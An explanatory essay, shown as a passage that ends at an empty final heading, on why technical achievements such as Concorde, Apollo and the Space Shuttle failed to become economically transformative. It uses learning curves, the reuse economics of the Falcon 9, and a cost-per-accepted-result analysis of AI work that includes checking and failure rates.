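# When landmark technical achievements fail to become economically transformative

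## What it takes for a working technology to change an economy

A machine can do what people once thought impossible without changing the economy. Concorde carried paying passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but nearly everyone else still crossed in slower aircraft. Other technologies began as expensive curiosities but became cheap and spread to most homes and workplaces.

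A technology is economically transformative when it changes the output, prices or work of a whole economy rather than a single niche. Many profitable products never do this. Those that do tend to be general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and which prompt further inventions in those industries. Computers are the usual modern example. Banks, hospitals and airlines all bought them, and then each wrote its own software and reorganized its work around the machines. But a technology that could be used widely can still be too expensive or too unreliable to transform an economy.

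### Inventions, achievements and innovations

In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention from innovation. He considered an invention external to the economy, like the discovery of a new continent. Innovation meant "doing things differently in the realm of economic life", and an invention became an innovation only when someone put it to economic use.

Cornet, Chavy-Macdonald and Foray (2026), in *Defining innovatisation*, add a third category, technological achievement, for advances that work and that people use, but that never have to cover their costs in a market. Usually a government pays, for reasons such as prestige or national security. Their main case is Apollo, which at its peak took more than 4% of the US federal budget. Spending on that scale employs many people and can lead to inventions elsewhere, so an achievement may matter to the economy without transforming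 it.

A technical achievement only has to work, but an innovation also has to be worth more to customers than it costs to make. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for something that costs $60 to make and sells for $70. The customer comes out $30 ahead and the seller $10, and economists call the $40 total the social surplus. A product that goes on sale and generates no surplus is a failed innovation. Cornet and colleagues argue that Apollo was not a failed innovation, because nobody ever tested it in a market. A firm that fails in a market learns what customers will pay and what its competitors charge. When one government buyer covers a few suppliers' costs, nobody has to find out how cheaply the product could be made, and the price can stay high for decades.

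### Four tests

Four tests help to explain which working technologies go on to spread:

- Cost curve: does the cost of making one unit fall as producers make more of them, and how fast?
- Reliability: how often does the technology do the job properly, and what does a failure cost?
- Operating cost: what does each use cost, once somebody has developed and built the thing?
- Complements: does everything else the technology needs already exist, such as airports, power grids, trained staff or new ways of working?

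The answers are only meaningful when compared with the incumbent, the existing way of doing the job, which may also be improving. A newcomer that costs twice as much as the incumbent and gets 10% cheaper every year will match the incumbent's price in under seven years if that price stays the same. If the incumbent gets 5% cheaper each year, matching it takes nearly thirteen years.

Complements are easy to overlook because established technologies already have theirs, usually built up over decades. In *Energy innovation*, a guest post on *Scientific American*'s former blog network, the researcher Stijn van Ewijk considers them the most important condition. A power plant has some value alone but far more when it feeds a grid, and roads likewise make cars much more useful. He concludes that a new technology performs comparably with an old one only when both have similar support.

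### How costs fall

The standard description of a falling cost curve comes from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied the cost of making airplanes in 1936. He found that cost fell as a power of the total number built so far. In symbols,

c(x) = c(1) · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b is a constant for that technology. Each time x doubles, the cost gets multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage drop at each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b), the form that *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives. A learning rate of 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) attaches to Wright's airplanes, corresponds to b of about 0.32.

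At that rate, ten doublings cut the unit cost to 0.8^10 of its starting level, or about 11%, but they require making 1,024 times as many units as at the start. A product whose maker stops after 16 units gets only four doublings, and the last unit still costs 41% as much as the first. Under this law, costs fall much further for products that people can make and sell in huge numbers than for those that are large, expensive and rare.

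Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes a loop in which more production lowers a technology's price, the lower price makes it worth using in new places, and the new demand leads to more production. A niche with rich or desperate buyers can pay for the first few doublings of total production, when few units are needed. Van Ewijk thinks people give niches too much credit, since some technologies made most of their progress only after they reached the main market. The two views are reasonably compatible, because each doubling takes more units than the last, and eventually only a mass market is big enough to buy them.

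Many technologies never enter this loop. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among the products that have not followed Wright's law, and *The structure of technological learning* (2026) cites nuclear reactors as a case of negative learning, where costs rose with experience. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a blog summary of research on low-carbon technologies, gives several reasons for the difference. Standard products learn faster than customized ones because an improvement in one factory works everywhere. Products with few or loosely connected parts are easier to improve piece by piece. Short projects also help, because if a plant takes ten years to plan and build, testing an idea takes ten years too. There must also be room for improvement, and lumber, for example, is already about as cheap as it will get.

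According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, the curve holds only for technologies that have already reached the market, and costs may even rise before then. Anyone who extrapolates from a prototype is therefore guessing at c(1) as well as b.

Costs and production could be linked because producing more lowers costs, or because cheaper goods sell more. To separate these effects, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American arms production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the battlefield and had little to do with prices. They gathered 152 monthly series on labor productivity and cost figures for more than 500 military products. Output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, while the labor needed for each car kept falling.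 That pattern could reflect accumulated experience or costs that simply fell with time. Across all the data, they attribute the fall about equally to experience and to a time trend unrelated to how many units a factory had made. The effect of experience also varied a lot between products. A government that pays for extra production should therefore expect it to reduce costs by less than the raw experience curve suggests, though part of the remaining fall may happen anyway.

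The law has held up fairly well as a forecasting tool. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that it and Moore's law, under which cost falls by a steady percentage per year, have beaten several alternatives in tests on about 60 technologies. The two laws give nearly the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially, but it is still unclear which one to trust after growth slows.

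Baumgärtner and Farmer show how a falling cost curve can flatten out. The price of wind turbines has dropped by about 4% a year since 1980, but a wind farm's other costs, including other equipment, installation and permits, have not dropped on average. They therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines get. The same effect limits any product with a cost component that doesn't fall. If 30% of a product's cost stays fixed and the other 70% falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, about 37% of the starting cost remains after ten doublings, compared with 11% if the whole cost fell at that rate.

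Wright's law covers the cost of making a technology, not the cost of using it. The distinction hardly matters for solar and wind farms, because their annual running costs are only 1% to 3% of the initial investment. It matters more for airliners, which burn fuel on every flight no matter how cheaply they were built. AI is more like an airliner, because each task uses computing time and often a person's time to check the output.

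### What one usable result costs

AI work is usually priced per attempt, and some attempts fail. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A system that succeeds one time in five needs five attempts on average, so a correct answer costs five times as much as an attempt. The cost is infinite if the system never succeeds.

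Their measure leaves out the work of finding out which attempts succeeded. Adding that gives the cost per accepted result:

cost per accepted result = (attempt + checking) / success rate

The formula holds if checks catch every failure and if each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last.

Suppose a person would do a task for $100. An AI attempt costs $3, and checking it takes $20 worth of a person's time. Comparing $3 with $100 leaves out the checking and the failed attempts. At a 50% success rate, a usable result costs $23 / 0.5, or $46. At 20%, it costs $115, and the person is cheaper. The cost ratio, meaning the cost of having AI do the task divided by the cost of having a person do it, is 0.46 in the first case and 1.15 in the second. AI and the person cost the same at a success rate of 23%.

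If the AI were free, the cost would drop from $46 to $40 at 50% success, and from $115 to $100 at 20%, which only matches the person's cost. Cheaper computing hardly helps because most of the money goes on checking. Halving the checking cost instead would bring the total at 50% success down to $26.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of AI on professional tasks, applies the same formula to real work. GPT-5's attempts were 474 times cheaper than the experts' own work, but only 1.63 times cheaper with expert review and repeated tries included. GPT-5 is an old model now, and a higher success rate would improve the result, but the cost of review will remain as long as somebody reviews everything, however good the model gets.

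Repeated attempts are also less independent than the formula requires. If the AI always succeeded on half of the tasks and always failed on the other half, the average success rate would still be 50%, but retrying a failure would waste money. The sensible policy would be to try each task once and hand the failures to a person, which would cost $23 plus half of $100, or an average of $73 per task. The cost for real systems is presumably between $46 and $73.

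Checks also miss some errors. If the success rate is still 50% and the checker accepts one bad draft in ten, 100 attempts yield 55 accepted results, of which 50 are good and five are bad. The attempts cost $2,300, or about $42 per accepted result, which is less than the earlier $46 before counting any damage from the errors. If each bad result later does $500 of damage, the total rises to $4,800, or about $87 per accepted result. At $640 of damage per error, the cost reaches $100 per accepted result, the same as using a person.

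That comparison ignores the mistakes people make without AI. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) counts only the excess errors, those beyond what people would have let through without it, and then asks how costly an error must be to cancel out the tool's benefit. He calls this the break-even defect cost. In an experiment where consultants used GPT-4 on a problem chosen to be hard for it, they finished sooner than the control group but were wrong more often. Lijo calculates that the help was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time to correct, and few business errors can be fixed that quickly.

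A company could stop checking an AI system's work if the system were reliable enough, but establishing that reliability takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate on some kind of task is below 1%, the company needs about 300 checked drafts in a row without a mistake. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a compromise in which experts grade outputs on pilot tasks and use the grades to set a threshold. The AI then releases answers that clear the threshold and passes the remaining tasks to a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as tasks get longer, automation gets cheaper while verification gets more expensive, because experts are scarce and mistakes take longer to surface. It predicts that firms will instead deploy the work unchecked and let the risks accumulate. In that case, the lack of checking would not slow adoption,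 but the costs would come later and might fall on others.

### Human-level at what price?

In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (February 2015), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, pointed out that people used "human-level AI" to mean both a machine that replicates human cognitive behavior at any cost and one that does so for the price of a human. She wrote that the first could plausibly arrive years earlier and should arguably be much less exciting economically. People tended to imagine both arriving together, apparently because they lacked words to tell them apart.

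Early humanlike AI means the first AI systems able to do most of what people do at work, whatever they cost to run. It is close to Grace's any-cost machine. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level. It should for some questions, such as how people would react to it or whether it might acquire resources by illicit means. For questions about jobs and economic growth, the relevant system is one that costs about as much as a human worker. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 asked when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", so their forecasts are for a milestone that may come well after early humanlike AI.

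The gap between an AI first doing a task and doing it as cheaply as a person could last years. Suppose the first such system charges $10,000 for the $100 task. If its price halves every year, it matches the person's in under seven years, and if it falls tenfold every year, in two. Checking and failures lengthen the wait. At a 50% success rate with $20 of checking per attempt, the price of an attempt has to fall to $30 before the AI is as cheap as the person, which takes more than eight years of halving. At a 20% success rate with the same checking cost, no positive price is low enough, so the AI can't match the person's cost until it gets more reliable or somebody finds a cheaper way to check it.

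AI Impacts was reluctant to estimate the length of the delay. When it last revised the page, in 2022, few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short delay. But some did cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person, so the group thought it was hard to infer anything useful.

A human's wage may also be the wrong benchmark for some of the work. Skills develop unevenly, as Grace noted, so a machine that matches people at everything would be far better than them at many things, as computers already are at arithmetic. Companies will pay more than a person's wage for a machine that does what no person can, and AI Impacts gives the microscope as an example. An early system that costs several times a salary could therefore find customers in the same sort of niche where other expensive technologies got their first few doublings.

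## Concorde

Concorde attracted the kind of customers who buy expensive early versions of a technology. They paid about 20% more than the first-class fare to cross the Atlantic in half the usual time. Their fares eventually covered operating costs on one route but never came close to covering the cost of the aircraft.

### From 500 aircraft to 14

In 1959 a British government committee recommended building a supersonic airliner to carry 150 passengers between London and New York at 1.8 times the speed of sound, along with a smaller, slower one for shorter routes. The committee thought airlines might want between 150 and 500 supersonic aircraft by 1970. Aubrey Jones, the minister who suggested a joint project to the French, later admitted that his department had never tried to estimate the size of the market, as Myddelton (2007) recounts in *They Meant Well*, a critical history of six British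 government projects.

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together in November 1962, based on a twenty-page design study, and to split a development cost of £160 million (£2.4 billion in 2007 prices). The agreement was an international treaty with no cancellation clause. Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, had insisted on leaving one out because he feared the French would withdraw. Two years later, the British wanted to withdraw. Their lawyers warned that France could sue in The Hague and might win £200 million, so the government stayed in the project. British ministers wanted to cancel at least three more times over the next decade, and the French also wavered at least three times, but the two sides never did so at the same time.

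In 1962 nobody knew exactly what they would have to build. Engineers enlarged the wing and fuselage and raised the capacity from 90 passengers to 130 by 1967. By 1973 the estimated development cost had reached £1,065 million, more than three times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation. Until 1968 the governments paid all the manufacturers' costs, however high, plus a profit. Myddelton thinks the equal partnership, in which two governments and four companies had to agree on every important change, may have added as much as a third to the cost.

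Airlines had taken out 74 options on Concorde by 1967, each for a small deposit. In 1968 the British manufacturer forecast sales of at least 200 to 250, even if governments banned supersonic flight over land, and officials were still using that forecast in 1972. Most of the airlines had cancelled their options by the end of that year, and Pan Am and TWA cancelled theirs in January 1973. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought the aircraft. Passenger service began in January 1976, and the fleet eventually numbered 14.

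Building fourteen Concordes doubled cumulative production only 3.8 times. Even if costs had fallen 20% with each doubling, as they did for Wright's airplanes, the fourteenth would have cost about 43% as much as the first. If airlines had bought 150, the last would have cost about 20% as much as the first, and if they had bought 500, about 14%. The 43% figure may be too optimistic, because Britain and France each insisted on having an assembly line, one near Bristol and one in Toulouse. If experience on one line didn't reduce costs on the other, the seventh and last aircraft from each would have cost 53% as much as its first. In 1974 the British government disclosed that it expected to lose £200 million on manufacturing alone, on top of development costs that it would never recover.

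### Why it cost so much to fly

Below the speed of sound, pressure waves travel ahead of an aircraft, and the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above that speed, the waves can't get ahead, so they pile up into shock waves. The shock waves take energy to make, which adds drag, and people on the ground hear them as a sonic boom. Supersonic travel uses about five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic travel.

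A thin body and narrow, swept-back wings reduce drag, but such wings give little lift at takeoff and landing speeds. Engine design involves a similar trade-off. Ordinary airliners use turbofans, which have a large fan that pushes a lot of air backwards fairly slowly. A turbojet works better at Mach 2 because its exhaust is narrow and very fast, but it is noisy and wastes fuel near an airport.

Concorde had a slender triangular wing. When the aircraft flew slowly with its nose high, air swirled over the wing in vortices that provided extra lift. Movable ramps in the engine inlets slowed the incoming air by 1,000 miles an hour within 14 feet. Pumps moved fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced, because the small control surfaces used for this on other airliners would have caused too much drag. Making all of this work took about 5,500 hours of test flights, roughly four times as many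 as a subsonic aircraft of similar size would have needed.

Concorde could carry little weight in passengers. It weighed about 400,000 pounds at takeoff, and half of that was fuel. The structure and engines took up most of the rest, leaving 25,000 pounds, or about 6% of the total, for passengers and their bags. Because this share was so small, minor errors could sharply reduce the number of passengers on board. If the aircraft needed 1% more fuel than expected, it had to carry another 2,000 pounds and leave behind eight of its hundred passengers. With 2% less range, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

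The Boeing 747, which entered service six years before Concorde, makes the natural comparison:

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload as a share of takeoff weight | about 6% | about 20% |
| Seats | about 100 | three to four times as many |
| Purchase price | about 2 | 1 |
| Running cost | about 2 | 1 |
| Cost per seat-mile, British Airways estimate, 1974 | more than 3 | 1 |
| Hours flown per day, first ten years | 2.33 | 13.66 |

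(The price and cost rows take the 747 as 1.)

The cost figures are consistent if the running cost is per hour of flight. With twice the 747's hourly cost and a quarter of its seats, Concorde cost eight times as much per seat per hour. It flew the same trip in about half the time, so each seat cost about four times as much per trip, or three times if the 747 had only three times as many seats. Myddelton puts maintenance at more than 40% of Concorde's operating costs.

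An airliner earns back its purchase price only while flying, and Concorde spent most of its service life on the ground. British Airways had planned to fly its Concordes 7.5 hours a day but averaged only 2.6 in the first five years. Concorde cost twice as much as a 747 and flew about a sixth as many hours a day, so it had to recover nearly twelve times as much of its purchase cost per hour of flight.

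Only the London to New York route made money in those years. Concorde's range suited the Atlantic, but on longer trips it lost time to refueling stops, and a long-range version of the 747 could get from London to Sydney sooner. Concorde cut the flight to New York from seven hours to three and a half, but Myddelton adds three hours for getting to and from airports and waiting in them, so the whole trip fell from ten hours to six and a half. Concorde also drew some of its passengers from premium seats on British Airways' own 747s. The airline expected Concorde to cost it up to £25 million a year, including £9 million in premium business lost from its other flights.

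### Booms, fuel and the 747

Concorde's planners had expected to sell it for routes all over the world. The American military had been collecting complaints about sonic booms since the mid-1950s, and tests over cities suggested that people would not get used to them. In St. Louis, 90% of the residents interviewed felt the booms interfered with their lives in some way. After tests over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of people said they could not accept repeated booms. One record-breaking bomber flight from Los Angeles to New York broke windows and led to more than 10,000 complaints. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and Concorde could not fly supersonically over Europe either.

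Concorde's makers aimed for a takeoff no louder than that of the jets in service in 1962, but by 1976 ordinary jets had become much quieter. Protests and lawsuits kept Concorde out of New York until late 1977, almost two years after passenger service began.

Most of the airlines that turned Concorde down had cancelled by the end of 1972, before the American ban and before fuel prices rose sharply after the Yom Kippur war of October 1973. This suggests that neither was the main reason, although the rise in fuel prices did hurt Concorde more than aircraft that burned less. The airlines may well have expected the ban, because officials had been discussing one since the late 1960s. But Pan Am explained its decision by comparing Concorde with wide-bodied jets, which had more range and payload and lower operating costs. The 747 had made long flights much cheaper per seat, and airlines that were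 losing money cared more about that than about speed.

Boeing paid for the 747 itself. It had resisted paying even a quarter of the cost of developing its own supersonic airliner.

### The American and Soviet attempts

President Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner program in June 1963, a day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. The government agreed to pay 75% of the cost, and later 90%. Boeing's winning design, the 2707, was supposed to carry about 300 people at Mach 2.7 on wings that swung outward for landing and folded back for high speed. The hinges and the structure around them weighed so much that the aircraft could no longer cross the Atlantic with a full load, and each fix added weight elsewhere. Boeing gave up on the swinging wings in 1968. The replacement design would have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carried two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice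 as much to buy.

Congress ended the Boeing 2707 program in 1971, after it had cost more than $1 billion by Myddelton's account. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists in American politics, attributes the decision to widespread public opposition. Much of that opposition concerned sonic booms, but the project was already in serious trouble. In late 1969 the government tightened the aircraft's noise limit, which meant heavier engines and a heavier wing. Boeing replied that it no longer planned to put the 2707 into production.

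The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 flew in December 1968, a few months before Concorde. It had to burn extra fuel in its exhaust the whole time it was supersonic, while Concorde did so only briefly, and the first version could fly just 1,600 miles. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed each other notes. *Supersonic transport*, a reference article, dates the last passenger flight to June 1978, though other accounts date the end of service by Aeroflot, the state airline, to 1983. Soviet planners had worried much less than Western airlines about the cost of a seat, but the fuel bill helped persuade even them to stop.

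### Physics, prestige and bad decisions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, thinks supersonic airliners failed mainly because of physical limits. Governments often subsidize a new technology in the hope that experience will make it cheap enough to sell without help. Potter calls this a "push" strategy and accepts that it worked for solar power. But it works only if the technology has enough room to improve, and he thinks supersonic flight had too little. More production would have made each Concorde cheaper to build, but the plane would still have created shock waves, so the fuel bill and the noise would have remained.

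The later record mostly supports him. Between 1986 and 1999, NASA worked with Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the main American engine makers on technology for a 300-seat supersonic airliner that could compete on cost. They had better materials and computers than Concorde's designers, and planned from the start for the airliner to fly supersonically only over water. They still struggled to match the seat-mile costs of ordinary jets, and noise limits kept tightening before they could meet them.

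Potter's argument shows that a supersonic seat will cost more than an ordinary one, at least with any engine now in service, but not that too few people would pay the difference. People buy private jets, which also cost far more per seat than airliners.

Blake Scholl, the founder of Boom Supersonic, argues in an essay for Big Think that governments specified Concorde, like Apollo, for prestige, and so built something nobody would have designed for customers. It had about twice as many seats as a 747's first-class cabin, at fares well above first class, and it often flew half empty. He thinks supersonic travel should have begun with a business jet for five to ten people, which could have paid for a series of larger and faster aircraft. Entrepreneurs in the 1970s were working on one, but they went bankrupt after the 1973 US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land removed the coast-to-coast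 routes it needed.

Starting with a niche of rich buyers is a plausible path, but nobody has been able to try it. Scholl is less convincing about the ban, which he suspects was partly meant to protect American manufacturers from Concorde. Aerospace America attributes it to complaints about annoyance and damage from military aircraft, and the tests over St. Louis and Oklahoma City had produced the same complaints years before Concorde flew. Scholl also has an aircraft to sell, and his case depends on supersonic travel having failed for reasons his company can avoid.

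David Henderson, who had been chief economist at Britain's Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s, was interested in why governments kept paying for Concorde. In 1977 he described Concorde and a British nuclear reactor program as "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". *Two British Errors* (1977) estimated that together they had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. Concorde's supporters often cited its side benefits, so Henderson tried to value those too. He estimated that prestige and technical spin-offs were worth about as much as the noise and related nuisances cost, and that the effect on the balance of payments was slightly negative. He considered the total too small to matter much.

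Henderson blamed the way Whitehall worked. The engineers who advised ministers on the project also wanted it to continue, and officials in other departments rarely saw the evidence they needed to object. Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, checked this against the government's archives and found it largely right for the 1960s. But by 1970 officials were giving plain warnings. The Ministry of Technology told its minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was not an economic project and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. Rippon told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge. Officials at the Board of Trade urged their minister to argue for cancellation, but he sent the Cabinet a paper that avoided the question. Kelsey concludes that ministers, rather than officials, misled the Cabinet.

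The politicians had reasons to support Concorde that did not depend on sales. They feared that the British Aircraft Corporation would collapse without it, and they wanted French support for joining the European Economic Community. In December 1970 the Cabinet dropped the BAC 3-11, a wide-bodied subsonic airliner of the type that came to dominate the industry, partly because the government could not afford both it and Concorde.

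Better decisions would have saved most of the money but would not have made Concorde cheaper to fly. Henderson's account therefore explains the size of the loss, while Potter's explains why there was a loss at all. Of the three accounts, only Scholl's predicts that a smaller aircraft could have succeeded.

### The later profit

British Airways eventually made an operating profit from Concorde. In the early 1980s the British government stopped paying for the aircraft's technical support and expected the airline to ground it. Instead, in 1982 the airline paid £16.5 million for the spares and other items and took over the costs. It raised fares, gradually cut back to New York and charter flights, and ended some expensive fatigue tests. The aircraft flew so rarely that the tests already done covered more flights than they would ever make.

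British Airways didn't have to earn back the price of its Concordes. In 1979 the British government wrote off the £160 million it had provided to buy them, and taxpayers had already absorbed the development costs. Myddelton puts the total loss to Britain and France at about £9.6 billion in 2007 prices. That is nearly £690 million for each of the 14 aircraft, almost seven times the price, excluding spares, that British Airways paid for each of its first five.

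The profit still counts in Scholl's favor, because it shows that some travelers would pay the full running cost of supersonic flight, including fuel. But the airline found enough of them on only one scheduled route, which joined two of the richest cities in the world. A manufacturer that had to recover its own costs would have needed many more routes or much higher fares. Scholl's business jet would have needed fewer passengers per flight, but its makers would still have had to recover the development costs of an aircraft and an engine from a small number of sales.

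The small fleet also made British Airways dependent on Air France to share the cost of maintenance and parts. If Air France stopped flying Concorde, British Airways would have to pay almost twice as much. Air France had never done as well with the aircraft as British Airways, and its interest faded after one of its Concordes crashed outside Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and air travel slumped after September 11, 2001. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

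### New rules and a new aircraft

The overland ban may soon end. In July 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a limit on sonic booms, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). Aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the boom's pressure at ground level was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot (AIN, 2026). AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the agency also plans a rule on takeoff and landing noise and wants to finish both rules by mid-2027.

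The first flights over land would probably be only a little faster than sound. Air near the ground is usually warmer than air at cruising height, and sound travels faster in it, so a sonic boom bends upward on its way down. At low supersonic speeds, the boom can turn back up before it reaches the ground. This effect, called Mach cutoff, does not occur at speeds like Concorde's. The rule would open some of the routes that Scholl's argument depends on, but without most of the gain in speed.

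Boom's demonstrator, the XB-1, passed Mach 1 in January 2025, and the company is developing a Mach 1.7 airliner called Overture. Scholl promises initial fares a quarter of Concorde's. Boom has advantages over the engineers of the 1960s, including carbon-fiber structures and computer simulations that replace much of the wind-tunnel work. But it has to persuade airlines to buy the aircraft. Boom has also not followed Scholl's advice to begin with a business jet, so the small-aircraft theory will remain untested even if Overture fails.

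Boom Supersonic's Overture had a target of 2029, but in October 2026 Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, one of the aircraft's first customers, said it would take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom is making its own engine because none of the three big jet-engine makers would build one for the aircraft. It first ran the engine's core on November 21, 2026 (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). Boom will first use the core on the ground, in 42-megawatt gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centers, and plans to start delivering the turbines in mid-2027.

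Some observers see the turbines as a sign that the company is drifting away from aircraft. They could also help the company build them, because a power business might buy far more engine cores than an airliner program would, and so pay for several doublings of production. Concorde had a similar arrangement. Its engine came from a British bomber, the TSR-2, and the defense budget was going to cover much of the development cost until the government cancelled the bomber. Selling turbines could make Overture's engines cheaper to build, but the airliner would still have to overcome supersonic drag on every flight.

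## Apollo, the Space Shuttle and reusable rockets

Fuel kept Concorde expensive no matter how many aircraft its makers built, but it hardly affects the cost of a rocket launch. The propellant for a Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX flies most often, costs a few hundred thousand dollars, well under 1% of the price of a launch. Most of the rest pays for the hardware, which nearly all launch companies throw away after one flight, and for the people who build and prepare it. Launches therefore had much more room to get cheaper than supersonic flights did, but getting there still took about fifty years.

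### One buyer for Apollo

The US government spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or $257 billion in 2020 prices. According to Cornet and colleagues, the way NASA bought things led to the program's inattention to cost. NASA was the only buyer, and few companies had the engineers and factories to compete for the big contracts. Once a company was making a rocket stage, switching to another company usually cost more. NASA awarded 30% to 50% of its commercial contracts by value without competition.

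Most of the main contracts were "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning NASA paid whatever the work cost, plus a set profit of about 7%. Suppose a company estimated that a rocket stage would cost $100 million and agreed to a fee of $7 million. It would make the same $7 million whether the stage cost $150 million or its engineers built it for $80 million, and if they built it for less, it could expect a smaller fee on the next one. Companies therefore did best by bidding low and letting the costs rise later.

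NASA had reasons for accepting these terms. Nobody could specify the hardware in advance, and companies might have refused to build factories for a program that could end after a few missions. NASA did try to strengthen the incentives, going from one contract that tied profit to performance in 1961 to about 200 in 1966. But contractors asked for higher fees for taking on risk, and a 1971 comparison with similar firms found that the new contracts had not made them more efficient. A bonus for beating a cost target helps only if the target is sensible, and without competing suppliers NASA had no good way to tell what a rocket stage should cost.

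Few of these rockets were built, either. The Saturn V, Apollo's Moon rocket, flew 13 times, so its cumulative production doubled fewer than four times, about the same as Concorde's.

### The Shuttle's missing flights

The Space Shuttle was supposed to make launches cheap by reusing the same spacecraft. In the early 1970s NASA expected about 50 flights a year at around $10.5 million each, or roughly $55 million in 2010 prices. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and averaged between four and five flights a year over its thirty years of service. Pielke and Byerly (2011), in *Shuttle programme lifetime cost*, put the average cost of a flight in its operational years at about $1.2 billion in 2010 prices, some twenty times NASA's estimate. Including development costs, the average was about $1.5 billion.

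*How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) compares rockets by the cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit. Its figures imply about $62,000 for the reusable Shuttle and $5,600 for the expendable Saturn V, an elevenfold difference. Part of the reason is that the Shuttle also had to lift its winged orbiter, which weighed about three times as much as the heaviest cargo it could carry and had to return to Earth.

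The cost of launching a reusable rocket has four parts:

cost per launch = build cost / number of flights + refurbishment + discarded parts + yearly fixed costs / launches per year

Reuse shrinks only the first part, and the Shuttle did badly on the other three. Some 24,000 heat-resistant tiles protected the orbiter as it re-entered the atmosphere at orbital speed, and technicians had to inspect them after every flight. For much of the program they also removed the three main engines for checks. Ships towed the two solid-fuel boosters back from the Atlantic, and workers took them apart and sent the pieces to Utah for refilling. The external fuel tank burned up, so every flight needed a new one. NASA had planned to get an orbiter ready in about two weeks, but its fastest turnaround took more than seven weeks.

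Slow refurbishment raised the cost per flight mostly by spreading fixed costs over fewer flights. Suppose the permanent workforce and launch sites cost $3 billion a year, regardless of how often the Shuttle flew. That comes to $60 million per flight with 50 flights a year, and $600 million with five.

Accidents further reduced the number of Shuttle flights. NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The accidents killed 14 people, and each stopped flights for more than two years. After Challenger, the government also restricted commercial payloads on the Shuttle, which removed some customers who might have filled more flights.

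### How Falcon 9 made reuse pay

Around 2009, the prospects for private companies looked poor. The Space Review's *Can the private sector make a breakthrough in space access?* argued that breakthroughs usually take hundreds or thousands of trials. A launch attempt cost $50 million to $100 million, so a billion dollars would buy only 10 to 20. It also said that nobody had demonstrated a billion-dollar market for cheap launch.

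SpaceX got around the first problem by testing landings on flights that customers had paid for. A Falcon 9 has two stages. The lower one, the booster, lifts the rocket for about two and a half minutes and then drops away, and the upper stage carries the payload to orbit. After the stages separated, SpaceX could use the booster to practice landing without risking the customer's satellite. The booster turns around, fires some of its engines again to slow down, and lands upright on a pad or a ship. SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015 and first reflew one in 2017.

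A booster is much easier to recover than an orbiter. The booster separates at less than a third of orbital speed, so each kilogram has to shed only about a tenth as much energy, and it needs no Shuttle-style tiles. According to the investment newsletter longyield, one booster had flown 34 times by the end of March 2026, and refurbishment costs roughly $250,000 a flight.

Most of the saving from reuse comes in a booster's early flights. If a booster costs $30 million to build, its construction cost per launch falls to $3 million after ten flights and below $1 million after 34. After that, the upper stage is the main cost, because SpaceX still has to build a new one for every launch.

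NASA helped pay for the Falcon 9, but on different terms from Apollo. It agreed on a fixed price and required SpaceX to put in its own money, so SpaceX bore any overruns and kept any savings. SpaceX could also sell the rocket to other customers. Development cost SpaceX $443 million, a total NASA verified. Using its standard cost model, NASA estimated that developing the same rocket in-house would have cost $1.4 billion to $4.0 billion, depending on the approach.

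It is hard to know how much of that gap is due to the contract. Cornet and colleagues say the reasons are not fully established, and also mention a simpler design, in-house manufacturing and fewer layers of management. The comparison is also selective, because SpaceX was the most successful of 53 substantial American launch and space tourism ventures founded between 1980 and 2010. Just under half of those ventures had even partial success. A fixed price puts pressure on a company to cut costs, but many companies under that pressure fail.

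### The price and the cost

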